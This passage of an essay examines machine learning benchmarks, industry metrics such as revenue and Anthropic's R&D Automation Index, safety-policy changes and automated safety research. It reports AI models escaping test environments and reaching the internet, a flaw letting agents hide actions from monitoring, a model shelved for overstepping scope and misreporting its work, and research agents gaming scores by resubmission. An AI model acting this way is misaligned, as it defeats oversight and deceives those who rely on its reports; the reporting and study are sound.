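where stars are a kind of bookmark that programmers give to software they like. They divided each weight among the institutions behind the benchmark. The Gini coefficient for institutions was 0.89, and three countries produced 83 per cent of the benchmarks.

These results are less precise than they look, because Cebrian and colleagues used a language model to identify where each author had worked and did not merge different names for the same institution. The growing number of developers is also weak evidence of variety in method, since all the models compared are large neural networks.

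In their computer simulation, influence became less concentrated when new benchmarks appeared more often, but stronger penalties for tailoring a model to the test made little difference.

Researchers who build models of satellite images and other geographical data have almost the opposite problem. They choose their benchmarks so freely that readers can't tell which model is best. *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026) counts 401 benchmarks in 152 papers. About a third of the papers used none of the ten most popular ones, and the number of benchmarks that appeared in only one paper grew from 13 in 2022 to 98 in 2025.

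The Gini coefficient in this scattered field was 0.51, not far below the median of 0.60 that Koch and colleagues found for machine learning tasks in 2020. The two calculations differ somewhat, but the similar results are a reason to interpret the coefficient cautiously. It measures how unequally datasets are used, and it can be fairly high even where researchers share almost no datasets.

### The case for benchmarks

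In *Data Science at the Singularity* (2024), the statistician David Donoho attributes machine learning's rapid progress to "frictionless reproducibility", which arose from three practices that came together in the 2010s: researchers shared their data, shared their code and competed on the same tasks. Anyone could download last month's best program, confirm its score and try to improve it. In most sciences, repeating someone else's experiment takes months, as psychologists found when they replicated 100 studies in 2015.

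Koch, who has done much to document the drawbacks of benchmarks, also acknowledges their benefits. He told AIhub that on some tasks perhaps only five graduate students could evaluate a new paper in detail, but a benchmark makes its contribution clear to everyone. *Cultural Evolution and Deep Learning*, a University of Chicago page about his work, says the success of deep learning raises the question of whether effective science needs peer review.

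In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Moritz Hardt, of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, agrees with most criticisms of benchmarks, including that they favour large companies. He then asks why benchmarks worked. Researchers reused the same test data thousands of times, and by the usual rules of statistics this should have stopped benchmarks from working long ago.

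The rules do allow a good deal of reuse if researchers choose their programs without looking at earlier scores. For *k* programs and *n* test examples, there is at least a 95 per cent chance that every measured accuracy is within

√(ln(2*k* / 0.05) / 2*n*)

of the true value. With a million programs and the 50,000 images that ImageNet researchers usually tested on, this is about 0.013, or 1.3 percentage points. But researchers do look at earlier scores and keep whatever raised them, so the guarantee doesn't apply. Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* still treats it as an open question why the rankings should be reliable.

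Model rankings on ImageNet have mostly held up on new data. In 2019 Recht and three colleagues collected new test images by following the original ImageNet procedure as closely as they could. Existing models were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on these images, but ranked in nearly the same order. In 2024 Olawale Salaudeen and Hardt introduced ImageNot, a dataset as large as ImageNet but with different categories and collected by a different method. They trained the best-known ImageNet networks on it from scratch, and the networks ranked in exactly the same order as on ImageNet.

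These results favour benchmarks, because a decade of competition over one set of photographs produced designs that were also better at recognising other things. They are weaker evidence about whether benchmarks narrow research, because Salaudeen and Hardt compared neural networks only with one another and scored them by accuracy.

### Hardware, money and merit

In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker explains the narrowing differently. She argues that a research idea can win because it suits the computers and software of its day, whether or not it is the best idea. Researchers had most of the mathematics of deep learning by the 1980s but lacked machines that could run it at a useful scale.

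Graphics processors made large neural networks easier to train because they do the same simple arithmetic on large blocks of numbers, which is most of the computation in a neural network. In 2012 a team at Google trained a network with a billion connections on 1,000 computers. The next year Adam Coates and colleagues trained one of that size on three computers with graphics processors. Other methods gained less from graphics processors. In its usual form, a support vector machine compares every training example with every other, which takes about 1.7 trillion comparisons for ImageNet's 1.3 million images.

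The timing supports Hooker. Researchers had judged methods by accuracy for more than twenty years without settling on one, and then the hardware and the amount of data changed around 2012, so the metric alone can't explain the narrowing.

The field also moved so quickly because it rewarded accuracy, where graphics processors gave neural networks an advantage. If the ImageNet contest had ranked programs by how few examples they needed, or by how well a person could follow their reasoning, AlexNet might well have lost. Researchers would still have had fast new chips, but less reason to converge on one way of using them.

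Most of the industry money came after the result. Google hired Hinton in 2013, and Facebook hired LeCun the same year. Koch and Peterson estimate that by 2022 Google, Microsoft and Meta were spending at least $20 billion a year on artificial intelligence research, compared with about $6 billion from the US government. This spending helps explain why the field stayed with deep learning. A scientist at Apple told Koch and Peterson that adding data and computing guarantees some improvement, while nobody can predict an intellectual breakthrough. A company would probably reason this way even without a leaderboard.

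Much of the narrowing was also justified. Neural networks improved speech recognition on ordinary telephones, and AlphaFold, a network from DeepMind, predicted the shapes of proteins that biologists had spent years trying to determine. A researcher who stopped using support vector machines to recognise photographs in 2013 made a sound decision by almost any standard. The same decision is harder to defend where data are scarce or where someone has to justify the result to a patient.

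Older methods survived where they still scored well. In 2022 Léo Grinsztajn, Edouard Oyallon and Gaël Varoquaux tested methods on 45 tables of data, such as records of house sales, and found that combinations of decision trees still beat neural networks on tables of about 10,000 rows. Many businesses had never stopped using tree-based methods. In 2025 the developers of TabPFN, a neural network trained on millions of artificial tables, reported that it beat them on tables of up to about 10,000 rows.

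## What AI developers measure in 2025 and 2026, and what they have dropped

The companies that build the largest language models recruited heavily from academic machine learning, which had narrowed while it judged methods by benchmark accuracy. They still announce new models with benchmark scores, but they also have customers, investors and safety policies, so they may not judge their work by a single number. Most of the public evidence comes from two American companies, OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes Claude).

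### Benchmarks that run out

Developers usually report results on many benchmarks and stop reporting one when the best models all score close to the maximum. OpenAI emphasized multistep professional work when it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that the model beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a benchmark of such work at a fraction of the cost.

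Even a popular benchmark may last only a year or two. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from real software projects, and a model solves one if its changes to the code pass a set of tests. OpenAI helped select the problems in 2024, and for a time most leading developers cited the score. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped using it to measure progress in coding.

This weakens the comparison with chess. Programmers could pursue a higher chess rating for decades because their opponents kept improving, whereas a benchmark with 500 problems has a maximum score. Speech recognition is a closer match, because DARPA kept word error rate as its metric while it changed the tasks. AI developers also replace their tests but keep rewarding much the same thing, the share of checkable tasks that a model completes. Replacing tests makes it harder to tune a model to one dataset for years, but it doesn't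 help a method whose merits none of the tests measure.

Some organisations combine many benchmarks into one index that can keep rising. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes one of these. In the usual method, a model of ability *C* taking a benchmark of difficulty *D* has an expected score of

1 / (1 + e^(−*s*(*C* − *D*))),

where *s* describes how sharply scores rise with ability. Suppose *s* is 1 and two models are 5 and 6 units above a benchmark's difficulty. They score 99.3 and 99.8 per cent, which is too close to separate them reliably. On a harder benchmark, set at the weaker model's level, they score 50 and 73 per cent. The index works much like a chess rating, with benchmarks as the opponents. It also assumes that ability is a single quantity, so a model that is brilliant at a few things and poor at the rest gets a middling value.

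The length of task a model can complete is another candidate. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, times skilled people on a range of tasks and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In March 2025 it put this at about an hour for Anthropic's best model and found that the length had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. For an 80 per cent success rate, the same model's limit was only about 15 minutes. Later models can complete much longer tasks, so testers have to find or write problems that take a skilled person days.

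### Revenue

Revenue has no maximum. Anthropic disclosed its accounts in October 2026, when it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) to sell shares to the public. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) gives these figures from the filing.

| Period | Revenue | Operating loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $0.39 billion | $2.98 billion |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | $8.06 billion |
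| First half of 2025 | $1.16 billion | $2.14 billion |
| First half of 2026 | $16.29 billion | $0.69 billion |

Revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times that of a year earlier. Most customers pay according to how much they use the models, so revenue gives some indication of whether people find them useful, and a more direct one than a benchmark does. But revenue gives most weight to the largest buyers. Five customers supplied about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Making a model easier to understand or control increases revenue only if customers will pay for that.

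Other financial numbers would make worse targets. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, put a net loss of $80.7 billion in the headline. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) explains that $72.4 billion of this was an accounting charge. Anthropic had issued financial instruments that investors could convert into shares, and its obligations under them grew as its valuation rose, which increased the reported loss.

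### The share of research that AI does

In September 2026 Anthropic introduced the R&D Automation Index. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the index as a way for the public to follow how far AI systems are building their own successors. The index uses a scale from AL0, where people work without AI, to AL5, where AI works with no person involved. At AL4 the AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from general instructions while a person supervises.

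Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* It did none of the work at AL5. Anthropic based the estimate on internal messages and documents. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) adds that the company acknowledged that developers have no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky.

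OpenAI has a similar goal. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October 2025 that the company aimed to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

It is unclear whether a developer should want Anthropic's index to rise quickly. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic's business plan centers on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. A month after the filing, Anthropic announced that it would wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on future ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Investors may therefore treat a rise in the index as success while Anthropic deliberately slows that rise.

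Anthropic also disclosed that about 6 per cent of its computing for AI research and development went to safety work in one week of July 2026. Safety's share of the computing that AI systems directed was about 12 per cent. Anthropic called these estimates conservative and noted that some safety research needs people more than computers. Readers would need a regular series of these figures to tell whether safety's share is rising or falling.

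None of these numbers determines success at the leading developers the way the error rate did in DARPA's contests. But they tend to rise together, because a more capable model usually scores higher, finishes longer tasks, does more of the research and attracts more customers. A new method that made models worse at first would lower all of them. The numbers are only loosely linked, though. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, which was slow by its standards, and Zvi thinks growth was slow partly because users disliked several new Claude models.

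### Whether scaling crowded out other research

Several prominent researchers say the field narrowed when companies discovered that they could reliably improve language models by making them larger. Ilya Sutskever, who helped build AlexNet and was later OpenAI's chief scientist, made this claim in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. CTech quotes him as saying that "scaling sucked out all the air in the room" and that everyone began to do the same thing. He said companies liked scaling because it was a low-risk way to invest. He dates the age of scaling to about 2020–25, with ages of research before and after it. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he expected that making models 100 times larger would improve them but not transform them.

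Llion Jones puts more emphasis on the pressure on individual researchers. He is one of the eight inventors of the Transformer, the network design that nearly all language models now use, and chief technology officer of the Tokyo company Sakana AI. In a 2025 talk, he asked whether researchers hired for as much as a million dollars a year would feel free to try wild ideas. VentureBeat's *Sakana AI's CTO says he's absolutely sick of transformers* reports that he thought they were more likely to pursue easy gains to prove their worth. He proposed exploring more and publishing the findings even when this helped competitors. In the TED Talks Daily recording, he says that AI research is not a competition, since everyone wants the same technology.

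In June 2024, François Chollet, who designed the ARC visual puzzles to test whether programs can learn unfamiliar tasks, told Patel that OpenAI had set back progress towards general intelligence by perhaps five to ten years. He said this was because leading laboratories had stopped publishing and everyone had turned to language models. The same year, Yann LeCun advised students who wanted to build the next generation of AI not to work on language models. He said that large companies controlled that research and that students had little to add.

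In an interview with the Japanese bank MUFG, Jones denied having become "anti-Transformer" and said that research on Transformers was still producing major advances, particularly in programs that write software. He complained that too few people worked on the remaining problems, which a breakthrough might solve far more efficiently than further scaling.

Results on Chollet's own puzzles also weaken the monoculture criticism. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved about 5 per cent of them in 2024. In December of that year, the company's o3 model solved 76 per cent within the test's cost limit. o3 was still a language model, but OpenAI had used reinforcement learning (rewarding successful attempts) to train it to reason at length before answering. Researchers inside the supposed monoculture had found a new method that worked. This change also makes Sutskever's forecast hard to check, because developers now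 change training methods and model size together.

All four critics have founded or co-founded companies that pursue alternatives, so they would benefit if investors agreed with them. Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, which he calls "squarely an age of research company" in Patel's transcript, had raised $3 billion by the time of the interview. The critics' fundraising suggests that other approaches can still find support, though much less than scaling receives. Better evidence would be the share of staff and computing that each large developer gives to approaches other than its main one, but no developer publishes this regularly.

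### Anthropic's pledge to pause

The best-documented case of an AI developer dropping an aim is from February 2026, when Anthropic dropped a pledge in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy, first published in September 2023, set thresholds of dangerous capability, such as being able to help people with basic scientific training make biological weapons. If a model crossed a threshold, Anthropic would have to apply stricter safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described this as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause catastrophe without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Many readers took this to mean that Anthropic would pause if its safeguards weren't ready.

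The new version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It commits the company to delay development in only two situations. In the first, Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay as needed to contain the risk, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. In the second, all its competitors at that level can make a strong case that they have contained catastrophic risk. Anthropic will then delay until it matches them.

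Anthropic's main reason was that if a careful developer stops alone, the least careful ones set the pace. Anthropic (2026) also admitted that the thresholds had been much harder to apply than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial it supported gave ambiguous results, and stronger models are available by the time such studies finish. Governments had moved slowly, and Anthropic thought the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. It cited a RAND report's judgment that nobody could yet secure a model against the most capable state attackers.

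By this account, competition caused the change, and a company could face the same pressure without any benchmark. But measurement also played a part, because each threshold was a yes-or-no test and a yes could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that this gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, which they list as one reason for the change. Goodhart had warned of much the same problem when an authority has its own reasons to report success.

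The policy now also includes a capability metric. Anthropic's promise to delay in the first situation depends on its lead, which it can judge only by comparing its models with its competitors'. It counts a model as highly capable if, for example, the model could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. A pause used to depend mainly on danger, but now it also depends on whether Anthropic is ahead.

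The earlier pledge was weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund point out that a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if competitors didn't have similar ones. The original version allowed this only in an extreme emergency, and the second version broadened the exception. Williams and Freund already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. Their first reaction was negative, but they decided that admitting the limits was better than keeping a promise the company wouldn't honour. Anthropic didn't weaken the safeguards already in place.

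Others felt misled. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it in the comments on his post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. One commenter wrote that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Karnofsky replied that he had always presented such commitments as a route to regulation, usually with escape clauses, and had expected the policy to change greatly. Another commenter pointed out that the company's leaders stood to gain from its IPO.

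In Koch and Peterson's terms, Anthropic moved from formal towards organic evaluation. Its old policy listed specific safeguards for each level. The new one calls for a strong argument from developers that the risk is low, and Anthropic concedes that developers may disagree about which arguments are strong. It now publishes regular risk reports and a list of safety goals, and grades its own progress towards them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met one of these goals ahead of schedule in October by developing an automated method of finding ways around its safeguards that matched or beat the combined efforts of outsiders who do this for rewards.

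Anthropic dropped the implied duty to stop alone but kept the idea of a pause. In April 2026 it added a sentence confirming that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, as its history of the policy explains (Anthropic, 2026). In June it called for a verifiable way to slow or temporarily halt advanced AI development worldwide, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

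### Methods that developers keep secret

DARPA's speech contests required competitors to explain their methods to one another, but today's AI developers compete for scores without this rule. In its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI gave many benchmark results but withheld the model's size, training data and training method, citing competition and safety. It had published most of these details for GPT-3 three years earlier.

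The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, scores AI developers out of 100 on how much they disclose. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 40 in 2025. The researchers changed both the companies and the questions between editions, so the fall may partly reflect a harder test. In 2025 the companies disclosed least about training data, computing power and how their models affect users.

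The developers still know these methods, but the rest of the field has lost access to them. The knowledge itself could be lost if a company closed or the few people who understood a technique left. Some developers still publish their methods. In 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek described how it had trained its R1 model to reason, and laboratories elsewhere soon reproduced parts of the method. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, releases its OLMo models with their data and training code.

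Competition explains much of the secrecy, but security is a growing reason. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic is moving research into restricted computing clusters to protect its algorithms. Anthropic's risk reports may omit details of training methods. Secrecy also limits outside checks on safety. Zvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* says that developers who promised independent evaluators the same access as employees have given them less, partly to protect intellectual property.

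### Retired models

Researchers who study a commercial language model usually reach it through the developer's servers and have no copy, so if the developer withdraws the model, nobody outside the company can repeat their experiments. In March 2023 OpenAI gave users of Codex, a model for writing computer code, less than a week's notice that it would shut the model down. About a hundred academic papers had used Codex. After complaints, OpenAI said researchers could apply for continued access.

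Old versions of a model are worth keeping because researchers can use them to check claims about how it has changed. Later that year, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou reported that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers had fallen from 97.6 per cent in March to 2.4 per cent in June. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor noticed that every number in the test was prime. When they tested both versions on numbers that weren't prime, the March version still nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime", so neither could do the task. Narayanan and Kapoor could correct the finding only because OpenAI still offered both versions.

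In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights, or parameters, of every model it had publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. One reason it gave was that retiring models restricts research on them. The promise protects the weights from deletion, but outside researchers still can't repeat a result from a retired model unless Anthropic makes it available again. Keeping old models running uses computing power that could serve paying customers, so revenue is a plausible reason to withdraw them. Research on models whose weights anyone can download doesn't depend on such a promise.

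### Held-back models and training pauses

In 2026 both companies accepted delays for safety. Developers would rarely hold back a model that was ready to sell if capability and revenue alone decided what they did. That July an unreleased OpenAI model escaped its isolated test environment, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI paused some training of its most advanced models and moved resources to safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites as another reason early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be capable of very serious cyberattacks.

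In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. It resumed training on 1 October, after cutting the models off from the internet and having teams of AI agents look for ways out. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that outside evaluators had found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring.

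OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in late September. According to Bloomberg, the company said the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what kind of work it had done. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) cites the decision as an example of holding back a model that needed more time to meet safety standards, and says that the company's new safety requirements slow its releases.

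This is good evidence that test scores alone don't decide a release. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI put safety ahead of revenue, because business customers also want a model that does only what it has permission to do. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, less than two months later.

Anthropic's delay is harder to explain as ordinary quality control. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the company had moved the start of training for its next model from November to January and was transferring more than 100 additional employees to safety work. He said no incident had prompted this. According to Mathur, the delay is at least six weeks, in an industry where leading American developers are often only a few months apart and Chinese ones are generally six to twelve months behind.

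Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares rose on the news, though other factors may have moved the price that day.

The delay is also in some tension with Anthropic's argument in February that a developer who paused alone might make the world less safe, but the two are compatible because a short delay gives up little of a lead. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but thinks developers must slow down enough to make it safe. Anthropic chose this delay and can end it at any time, whereas many people had believed that the old pledge left it no choice. Amodei now wants legislation that would let regulators block a model's training, internal use or release if they judge the risk unacceptable.

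## AI safety research and automated research judged by scores

A regulator with the power to block dangerous models would need a way to tell which models are safe, and researchers have no agreed test. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See* that settling on one too early could do harm. They accept that benchmarks served capability research well, because its tasks have definite answers, such as whether a photograph contains a bird or who has won a game of Go. Researchers could therefore measure what programs did without first agreeing on what intelligence is.

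People still have to work out what "safe" and "aligned" (roughly, acting in accordance with human values) require. If researchers adopt a score before then, they will make quick progress towards whichever definition caught on first. Anyone still working on the definition will have no score to show and will look unproductive.

Fairness, one of their examples, shows the difficulty clearly. Suppose a program flags borrowers it expects to default.

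| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowers | 100 | 100 |
| Borrowers who default | 50 | 20 |
| Defaulters the program flags | 40 | 16 |
| Reliable borrowers it flags by mistake | 10 of 50 | 4 of 80 |

In both groups, the program flags 80 per cent of defaulters, and 80 per cent of the people it flags do default. But it wrongly flags 20 per cent of reliable borrowers in group A and 5 per cent in group B. Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 that when default rates differ, an imperfect program can't make all three of these figures equal across groups. Any of the three can be used as a benchmark score, but someone has to decide which matters.

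The two kinds of question are less distinct than Lotfi and colleagues suggest. The quality of a translation also depends on human judgement, yet translation programs improved greatly while researchers judged them by BLEU, despite its faults. Some safety questions have clear answers, such as whether an agent broke out of its test environment. The argument is most convincing for vaguer goals, where two careful judges might disagree about what they were judging.

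### Exaptation

In 1982 the palaeontologists Stephen Jay Gould and Elisabeth Vrba proposed the term "exaptation" for a trait that evolved for one function and later became useful for another. For example, bones that were once part of the jaw became part of the mammalian middle ear. Lotfi and colleagues apply the term to ideas. Bernhard Riemann worked out his geometry in 1854 as pure mathematics, and physicists needed it for general relativity sixty years later.

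Lotfi and colleagues say benchmarks impose an "exaptation tax" because ideas that score badly are less likely to survive until someone finds a second use for them. They give the example of the LSTM, a neural network with a kind of memory, which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1997. It attracted few citations for about a decade, but voice assistants later used it.

Another of their examples, the attention mechanism, fits less well. Attention lets a network give more weight to the relevant words in a sentence, and it became the basis of the Transformer. They credit this partly to computational linguists, who had kept their own standards of evaluation. But attention came from machine translation, so a field that relied heavily on BLEU still produced an idea that later proved valuable elsewhere.

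Researchers who used benchmarks produced AlphaFold and today's language models, which is an obvious objection to criticism of benchmarks. Lotfi and colleagues reply that benchmarks only select among existing ideas, and that someone had to keep working on neural networks while other methods scored better. They add that success in improving capabilities is no evidence that benchmarks will work for safety.

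The first part of this reply fits the history of the small groups that kept working on neural networks for speech recognition. But those groups survived while benchmarks dominated, so their history is better evidence that protected niches are valuable than that benchmarks destroy ideas. The second part is a good reason to check whether safety scores track safety, but it doesn't show that they fail to.

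Critics can also object that the claim of a loss can't be tested, because nobody can observe an innovation that never happened. Lotfi and colleagues concede that they can't name the lost ideas. They compare their case to conservation, where people protect species without knowing which will prove essential.

But unlike an extinct species, a lost idea can come back. Seppo Linnainmaa described the mathematical core of backpropagation, the standard way to train neural networks, in a Finnish master's thesis in 1970, and other researchers later worked it out independently. The comparison with species suits tacit methods better. The reply is also too large a concession, since researchers could test abandoned safety methods as Ferrari Dacrema's team tested neglected recommenders.

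### Safety scores that rise with capability

If a safety score mostly measures general ability, a developer can raise it by building a larger model and present the higher score as progress on safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) is named after this practice and measures how many benchmarks allow it.

They first gave each of 26 chat models a capability score, a weighted sum of its results on 12 ordinary benchmarks. They chose the weights that spread the models out most, and this single number captured about 71 per cent of the variation in the results. They then checked whether each safety benchmark ranked the models in the same order. If *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* is the number of models, the rank correlation (when there are no ties) is

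1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)).

Suppose the five most capable models, listed from most to least capable, come second, first, third, fifth and fourth on a safety benchmark. The squared differences in rank add up to 4, so the rank correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

| Safety benchmark | Property it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, for research on supervising stronger AI | 0.89 |
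| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests despite trick prompts | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity part | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, the ordinary capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability. The negative correlations are a different and worse problem, because more capable models were more sycophantic and knew more that could help someone build a weapon.

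Small choices in a formula can make a large difference. Suppose one model gets 60 per cent of its answers right and always states 60 per cent confidence, while another gets 90 per cent right and states 90 per cent. Both judge their own reliability perfectly. The Brier score, a common measure of such judgement, averages the squared gap between stated confidence and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. It gives the first model

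0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24

and the second 0.09, where lower is better. The second model wins only because it knows more. Across chat models the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while a measure that isolates errors of confidence had a correlation of 0.20.

A benchmark can correlate highly with general capabilities and still measure safety, because some safety properties may improve as models become more capable. Ren and colleagues infer that researchers should then work on problems that larger models won't solve, which is sensible if the trend continues. The figure of "around half" also depends on which benchmarks they counted, and their cut-off for a low correlation, 0.40, is imprecise. With 26 independent models, an observed correlation of 0.40 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0 to 0.7, and the range is probably wider here because many of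 the models came from the same families.

Later work has found more basic problems with benchmarks. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) cites a 2025 review of 445 benchmarks for language models, not only those for safety. More than half used a contested definition of what they measured or gave no definition. Slightly less than half had no reported argument or evidence that they measured what they were meant to.

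Branford and Kraft also describe RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used test of whether models produce hateful language. It relies on an outside program, the Perspective API, to decide what counts as toxic, and researchers came to treat that program's output as the correct answer. The API is due to close, after which researchers will no longer be able to score new models on the same scale as old ones.

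### Agents that improve safety scores

AI agents, programs that carry out long series of steps on their own, can now do some safety research. They do this most easily when a score shows whether an idea worked. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents work on ten known faults in language models, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. Chen and Kirchner are affiliated with Anthropic, and the agents ran on its model Claude Opus 4.8.

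For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small model for about 30 minutes and received a score. It then posted the result where the others could read it, and tried again. The score combined three to five benchmarks. If the untrained model scores *b* on a benchmark and the trained model scores *s*, out of a maximum of 1, training has closed a fraction

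*c* = (*s* − *b*) / (1 − *b*)

of the gap. A rise from 0.40 to 0.70 closes half of it. The overall score is the geometric mean,

(*c*₁ × *c*₂ × … × *c*ₙ)^(1/*n*).

If a method closes 0.50, 0.50 and 0.02 of the gap on three benchmarks, the average is 0.34 but the geometric mean is only 0.17. A method that fails to improve even one benchmark scores zero. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. They compared each small model with itself before and after training, so the improvement could not come from using a larger model, which was the main worry in *Safetywashing*.

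The agents improved the score for all ten faults. Their leading methods also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the methods selected for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. But when the agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise. This is direct evidence against relying on a single test, even for faults as narrow as these.

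The improvements were partial. In two comparisons on sycophancy, the full system closed 23 and 29 per cent of the gap.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers. All had at least a year's experience in technical AI safety and had written a paper on one of the faults. Each researcher had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The ideas covered seven faults, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours.

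Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison favored the agents. The researchers never saw a result and couldn't revise their ideas, whereas the agents' winning method was the best of roughly 150 that had received scores. The geometric mean increased the researchers' disadvantage, because an idea that missed one benchmark got zero and its author couldn't fix it. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. The agents' methods probably do work, given their results on unseen benchmarks, but the baseline in those tests was an untrained model, not the human ideas.

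In a separate experiment, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65 per cent on an automated safety audit, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released after its full safety training. The agent had been optimising its results on that audit, so the comparison favours its model.

Agents working on the same fault mostly chose the same method. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of their proposals trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and on power seeking, 95 per cent used one family of techniques. This looks like narrowing, although the agents switched methods on two faults when another worked better. A language model that rated novelty did not rate the human ideas as more original. On sycophancy, it gave them 36 out of 100 and the agents' winning method 39. When Chen and colleagues made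 the agents discard unoriginal proposals, the novelty rating rose to 64 and the benchmark score did not fall. In the safety audit, the more original method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy.

Some agents cheated, as Goodhart's law would suggest. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance.

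### Agents with an open question

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on work that has no automatic score. They took the central questions from two NeurIPS submissions that were not yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when the tabular data given to a neural network have changed in character. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to graphics processors for each question. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results as conference reviewers.

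The reviewers rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and their first hypotheses resembled those of the original authors. But they gave up on promising ideas after small, weak tests. The agent studying personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few internal signals from the network, found that none helped, and concluded that no such signal would. One reviewer called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

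The agents could also ask AI reviewers for criticism. Their own reviewing program never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds and identified many of the faults that human reviewers later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of redesigning the study. They also gave too much weight to the one outside reviewing tool that was lenient.

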